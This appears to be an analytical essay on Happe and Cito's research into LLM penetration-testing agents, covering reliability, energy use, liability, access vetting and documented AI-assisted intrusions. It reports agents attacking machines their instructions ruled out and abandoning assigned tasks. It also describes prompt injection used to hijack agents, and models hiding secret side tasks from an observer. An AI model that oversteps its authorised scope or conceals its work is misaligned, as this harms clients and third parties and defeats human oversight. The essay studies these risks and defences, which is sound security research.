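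Work on the second version of PentestGPT in 2026 found that agents misjudge how difficult a task is, whichever model they use. Neither remedy directly addresses this cause. These agents tend to spend too long on hopeless leads and abandon promising ones too early. Outdated information about the network has a similar effect. A team of agents would probably share the fault unless some part of the system could estimate difficulty better than the agents can.

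### Energy use

To put the environmental impact in perspective, Happe and Cito also cite a calculation by the writer Andy Masley that going vegan offsets about 400,000 ChatGPT text queries a year. The two best models in their Active Directory study averaged 165.75 queries an hour, which they convert to 0.145 million a year for an agent running continuously. The correct figure is ten times higher, about 1.45 million, since a year has 8,760 hours.

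The error reverses the comparison. With the paper's figure, one person going vegan would more than offset an agent running all year. With the correct figure, that person would offset 400,000 queries, which the agent would make in about 100 days, and offsetting the full year would take between three and four such people.

Counting queries probably also understates the problem. Masley's figure is for ordinary text queries, but an agent's queries often include long records of its earlier work. Happe and Cito cite an estimate that reasoning models such as o3 use 70 times as much energy as a small model such as GPT-4.1-nano.

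But few clients would run an agent all year. A two-hour test involves about 330 queries, less than a thousandth of Masley's 400,000, and 36 tests would involve about 3%. Happe and Cito suggest that a year of testing might prevent dozens or hundreds of ransomware incidents, whose clean-up also consumes resources, but they offer no calculation. Energy use is a weak objection to a single test by an LLM, but it could become a stronger one if companies ran LLM testers continuously.

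### Harder targets

Researchers prefer benchmarks with separate tasks that they can repeat exactly, but real networks provide neither separate tasks nor exact repeatability. Happe and Cito raised this problem in 2025, and newer models have made it more pressing. The GOAD test network resembles that of a badly maintained small or medium-sized company, and they now think it leaves little room to measure further progress. They suggest testing on networks with fewer vulnerabilities, several layers to get through, or defenders who respond to the attack.

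GOAD is still useful for measuring reliability. Both models failed to take all three domains in two of five runs, and a researcher could use the same network to find out why. Whether an agent counts as reliable depends largely on how many domains it is expected to take. In April 2026, Happe wrote in a netidee post that Gemini-3-Flash "reliably" took one or two domains, which is true, although it still cannot be relied on to take all three.

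The 32-step simulated attack that Claude Mythos Preview completed is a longer exercise, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Happe reports in the same post that, according to the institute, the model could exploit only systems with weak security. He adds that most systems have weak security, so this limit may protect fewer companies than it seems to. Completing the simulation shows that a model can finish a long attack, but a first success doesn't show how often it would do so.

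A test on a working network comes closer to a tester's job. Lin, Jones and colleagues, in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, set ten professionals and seven agents to work on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, which coordinates several sub-agents, came second, ahead of at least nine of the ten professionals. This is much stronger evidence of practical ability than a score on GOAD, because the university network was not built to be broken into. The result also makes poor reliability easier to accept, since human testers miss things too, and a client who hires one gets only a single run.

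## What dangers and social questions does the paper raise?

### Agents that leave their assignment

A penetration tester has permission to attack only the systems the owner has named. In their first Active Directory study, Happe and Cito told the models to attack only the practice network, but some attacked machines that the instructions explicitly ruled out. In another case, a model abandoned its task to work on an unrelated security problem. The 2025 paper doesn't report how often either happened, but on a client's network even one attack on the wrong machine could be an unauthorized break-in.

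The prompt set the limit on targets, but models don't always follow prompts. A firewall can block the forbidden machines whatever the model does. Later experiments by Irregular suggest that the problem extends beyond agents built for hacking. Offensive behaviour can emerge under current agent designs, and it is more likely when an agent can run any command, which is almost exactly the freedom a penetration-testing agent needs.

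Attackers can also hijack the agent itself. Happe and Cito point out that it holds private data, reads untrusted content, can take powerful actions and communicates with the outside world. An LLM receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text, so an attacker can hide an instruction in a file or web page that the model may follow. This is known as prompt injection. If the attack succeeds, the attacker gains the agent's capabilities and any passwords it has collected, and can use it against its owner or a third party. The victim would then struggle to identify the attacker.

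Testers can't easily remove any of these four ingredients, since the agent has to read whatever the target network returns. One of the defences in the paper, Google's CaMeL, separates the data an agent reads from the instructions that decide what it does next. This is awkward for penetration testing, where the next step should depend on what the agent has just read. Another tool, from Meta, continuously compares a model's reasoning with the user's stated goal, and seems better suited to catching an agent that has strayed from its task.

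An agent can expose its owner even when nobody attacks it. In 2026, Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, saw a hacker's whole operation because the hacker's agent had put the contents of a home directory online, including access keys, target lists and the agent's session logs.

Happe and Cito give a partial answer in the 2026 version of Cochise. The agent runs on a computer outside the target network and sends its commands to a machine inside it. The agent can run anything on that machine, but it cannot alter its own code, settings or logs. The separation also keeps an intruder on the target network from reaching the agent. Only the agent's computer needs an internet connection to reach the model, so the practice network can stay offline. Every command passes through the harness, so a person or another LLM can approve commands before they run.

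This design protects the records and the outside world better than it protects a client. A company can rarely take its network offline for a test, and a forbidden machine may be on the same network as permitted ones. Planted text also still reaches the model. Human approval would help with both problems, but it would require some of the labour that automation was meant to save.

### Client data, foreign models and liability

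When a tester uses a cloud model, whatever the agent reads on the client's network goes to the model's provider. Happe and Cito are concerned about both confidential data and the findings themselves. If the agent discovers a way into the client's network, a description of that weakness is stored on the provider's computers, possibly before anyone has fixed it. In his January 2026 slides, Happe adds that a handful of providers see all of this material from every tester who uses them.

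The obvious way to protect a client's privacy is to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Happe considered these models less capable in January 2026, so using one would have made the test less useful to the client. That loss is probably smaller now. In August and September 2026, attackers carried out successful intrusions using models from the DeepSeek and GLM families, both of which Happe lists as open-weight.

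Only a few countries produce LLMs, so testers elsewhere depend on those countries. Happe and Cito worry about access and about hidden behaviour, because a maker could train a model to act differently when it meets a certain trigger. They cite an experiment in which researchers gave models a main task and a secret side task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the secret task in 27% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 15%. Because the researchers assigned the secret task, the result is evidence that models can hide work from an observer, not that any maker has planted a backdoor. Running a model locally solves the privacy problem, but any backdoor would still be in the downloaded model.

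Liability is the least developed of these concerns. Happe and Cito imagine an agent that halts a company's operations with a destructive command unrelated to the test, then ask what would happen if the company were a power plant. They don't say who should pay for the damage. Candidates include the testing firm, the client who agreed to the test and the model's maker. If a power plant shut down, many of the people harmed would be customers who hadn't agreed to the test.

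The paper mentions a legal precedent in which a company was liable for advice from its LLM chatbot. This suggests that a company can't simply blame its software, but the precedent is of limited help because it concerned advice, and a client who hires a tester has accepted some risk of damage. The paper also says that the EU's AI Act requires organisations operating high-risk AI systems to give individuals meaningful explanations of the systems' decisions. Happe and Cito don't discuss whether a penetration-testing agent would count as high-risk, and a duty to explain a decision doesn't settle who pays for a crashed server. A log that the agent cannot alter may be more useful for settling that, because investigators could at least establish which command did the damage and whether a person had approved it.

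### Filters and vetted users

Happe and Cito argue that a filter cannot separate legitimate from criminal hacking, because both use identical techniques. In a covert test, the target's staff don't know that the attack is a test, so their awareness can't distinguish the two either. Legitimate and criminal hacking differ in their effect on the target, but that effect becomes clear only after the filter has allowed or blocked the request.

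This is a good argument against filters that judge techniques. But a provider can also check who is asking, which is one of the few things left to check if techniques can't separate the two groups. Happe raised this option in his slides, comparing it to banks' identity checks. In the 2026 Cochise paper, Happe and Cito observed that providers were increasingly choosing "structured access", in which the provider controls who may use a model and for what.

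In their 2025 paper, Happe and Cito also warn against using safety as an excuse to put ethical testing prototypes into "walled gardens" and sell them later. Their warning is about prototypes, but one could suspect the same motive in a company that restricts a powerful model while selling access to approved customers.

The case for vetting is that it can stop some attackers without much burden on testers who can prove who they are. The hacker whose agent exposed its home directory had also tried Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. Vetting also has a precedent in older security software. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) points out that some sellers of tools for covert testing check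 buyers' backgrounds.

The same episode supports the case against restrictions. The hacker relied mainly on DeepSeek, and Unit 42 thinks this was probably because other models have stricter controls. Happe and Cito's ethics study quotes an older argument that restricting dual-use tools can hinder the benefits more than the harms, because criminals can get equivalents on black markets while law-abiding users can't. Vetting could also exclude the small businesses and charities that researchers hoped cheap testing would help, since they are less able to go through an approval process. And it gives a few companies the power to decide who may test security.

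Vetting seems worthwhile for the strongest new models because it can give defenders some time before criminals have similar ones. It is much less useful for abilities that open-weight models already have.

### Should researchers publish their tools?

Researchers face a similar choice about their own prototypes. For the ethics study, Happe and Cito read 16 papers describing 15 prototypes, three of them their own. The papers on 13 of the prototypes discussed ethics, in anything from a full section to a paragraph on possible abuse, but only one mentioned an ethics board. Researchers released code or other materials for ten prototypes. The most common justification, given for nine prototypes, was that defenders need to prepare for attackers who use LLMs.

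The study provides more evidence that researchers know about the problem than that they do much about it. Eight prototypes came with a description of an isolated test environment, but Happe and Cito note that such environments typically protect the researchers' own systems, not necessarily other people's. Only three offered concrete advice on detecting attacks or fixing weaknesses. Some justifications also conflicted with the results. For example, Singer and colleagues reported strong results for Incalmo but argued in their ethics section that its small set of attack capabilities limited the harm it could do.

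Researchers disagree about how much of this work to release. Fang and colleagues, who built the website-hacking agents, withheld the details because they thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The Cybench benchmark team published its code so that others could check and extend the work. Happe and Cito lean towards openness. They compare a harness to a general-purpose testing tool, which the industry commonly releases, rather than to an exploit for one particular flaw. They think the added danger of autonomy calls for precautions such as human approval but doesn't justify secrecy.

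When they released Cochise, Happe and Cito added that criminals typically use off-the-shelf tools instead of building their own, so a readable research harness should mainly help researchers and defenders. By late 2026, those off-the-shelf tools included open-source AI testing frameworks. *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) reports that at least three groups had used one of these frameworks, Cairn, for lasting network access and financial theft. *ARTEX and Friends* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) gives defenders advice on intrusions that use ARTEX and similar frameworks. Cochise itself is a minimal research tool and adds little to what the underlying models can do. But the general argument for openness is weaker than it was in 2025, because a polished open-source agent is now the sort of ready-made tool that criminals prefer.

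### What attackers have done with LLMs

As of mid-2025, abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led Happe and Cito to conclude that attackers were using LLMs to speed up what they already did, not to invent new methods. Attackers used the models to look up information, write and debug malware, and compose deceptive messages. The most autonomous example was a propaganda service that ran about 100 fake social media accounts and let a model help decide when to use them. OpenAI had only just reported that attackers were looking into LLM-driven penetration testing.

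Within months of Happe and Cito's paper, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which AI agents attacked more than 30 organisations with minimal human involvement, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* (2025).

Human hackers sometimes did better than agents. The DeepSeek user whom Unit 42 described in July 2026 had an agent search for vulnerable systems, download published exploits and try them. When one product was a dead end, the agent surveyed ten product families and chose another. It found three systems running vulnerable versions, but could not break in because the pages it needed required a login. Working by hand, the user stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. In comments published by IT Brew, Unit 42's Andy Piazza said the attackers overall "weren't very successful".

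A case from September was far more serious. Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, describe an extortion attempt in which agents got into a company's network, collected passwords from its code and took control of its central store of credentials. They then used the company's AI services for further work, at its expense. This took less than 10 hours, and Unit 42 estimates that people would have needed about two weeks. The attacker used no zero-day. An attempt to plant backdoors failed because the company's code repository had strict controls on changes.

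The attacker also had an agent write an 80-page audit of the company's weaknesses, much like the report a penetration tester delivers. The similarity illustrates why a filter can't tell an attacker from a penetration tester. Unit 42 at first called the case a ransomware attack, but corrected this to an intrusion a day later (Cornelißen, 2026, *Zehn Stunden, fünf Agenten, kein Zero-Day*).

In November, Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covered one of the campaigns that used Cairn. EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) reports that the operators ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and obtained access or data at ten. The operators chose the targets and goals, sometimes supplied research, and could step in while Cairn worked. The attacks relied on basic security gaps,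 such as weak or default passwords.

Later that month, Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, described further campaigns in which agents used standard tools. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, reported more than ten of them between July and September. A person gained initial access, set the goal and made the strategic decisions, and the agent did the rest. The median gap between commands fell from 23.9 seconds while a person was at work to 1.4 seconds once the agent took over.

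These attacks fit Happe and Cito's forecast that interactive and autonomous use would converge, although a person still chose the targets and often gained the initial access. But older ways of working persist. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports on three attacks that the security firm TrendAI analysed. In one, 44 agents divided the whole process among themselves. In another, a person led the attack with an LLM's help, and in the last, an experienced operator used AI only to write tools.

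The finding about known methods also still holds. TrendAI compares the attackers' work to "looking for unlocked doors", and says AI lets them try thousands at once. But speed and scale are serious changes in themselves. A company that could once have noticed an intruder in the second week may now have only an afternoon to do so.

The published cases may not be typical. TrendAI and Unit 42 both learned a lot from servers that attackers had left exposed, so careless operators are probably overrepresented. Both firms also sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to stress the danger, although Unit 42 openly reported the DeepSeek agent's failures.

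### Attackers, defenders and junior testers

Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, reports that by August Unit 42 believed the advantage had moved from defenders to attackers. Happe had expected this shift in his April 2026 netidee post. A defender has to cover every path because an attacker needs only one that works. Attackers can also tolerate an unreliable agent, since a failed attempt does them little harm, but a defender's tools have to be right nearly every time.

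Happe adds that attacks are usually cheaper than defence. In one of his studies, the attacker's costs were 0.001% of the defender's. That study covered attacks on LLM systems that fix software bugs, so the ratio shouldn't be applied to company networks, where defenders have advantages it leaves out. They can test their own systems with full knowledge of how those systems work, and ordinary precautions stopped both the DeepSeek agent and part of the September attack. Agents also tend to leave recognisable traces, such as bursts of rapid commands and scripts full of explanatory comments, though attackers will presumably learn to hide these.

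Happe is "cautiously positive" about the long run, because better testing should make everyone more secure. Until then, he expects an uncomfortable period in which attackers' abilities grow faster than defenders can respond. His optimism depends on companies fixing the weaknesses that tests find. If they don't, cheaper testing will mostly produce longer lists of known weaknesses. He recommends basic measures, including installing software updates promptly, controlling access, keeping logs and dividing networks into separate parts.

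The paper's other social concern is work. Happe and Cito hope that LLMs will help less experienced testers, but they also cite research suggesting that relying on LLMs during education harms learning. The subjects of that research were people writing essays, so it is only indirect evidence about testers. By January 2026, Happe was asking what would happen if LLMs replaced the testers they were supposed to help.

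He is more specific in the April netidee post. Many real tests amount to working through a checklist, finding the easy problems and writing a report, and he thinks this part of the profession "is in trouble". Junior testers learn through these routine jobs, so if agents take over this work, it is unclear where future senior testers will come from.

This is also a safety problem because Happe and Cito want skilled people to supervise agents on live networks, and those people have so far learned by doing the work that agents are now taking over. Happe would prefer juniors to learn from LLMs by using them as sparring partners and on-demand experts. Whether that happens depends partly on clients, who have little reason to pay for a junior's training if an agent can do the same routine test for a few dollars.
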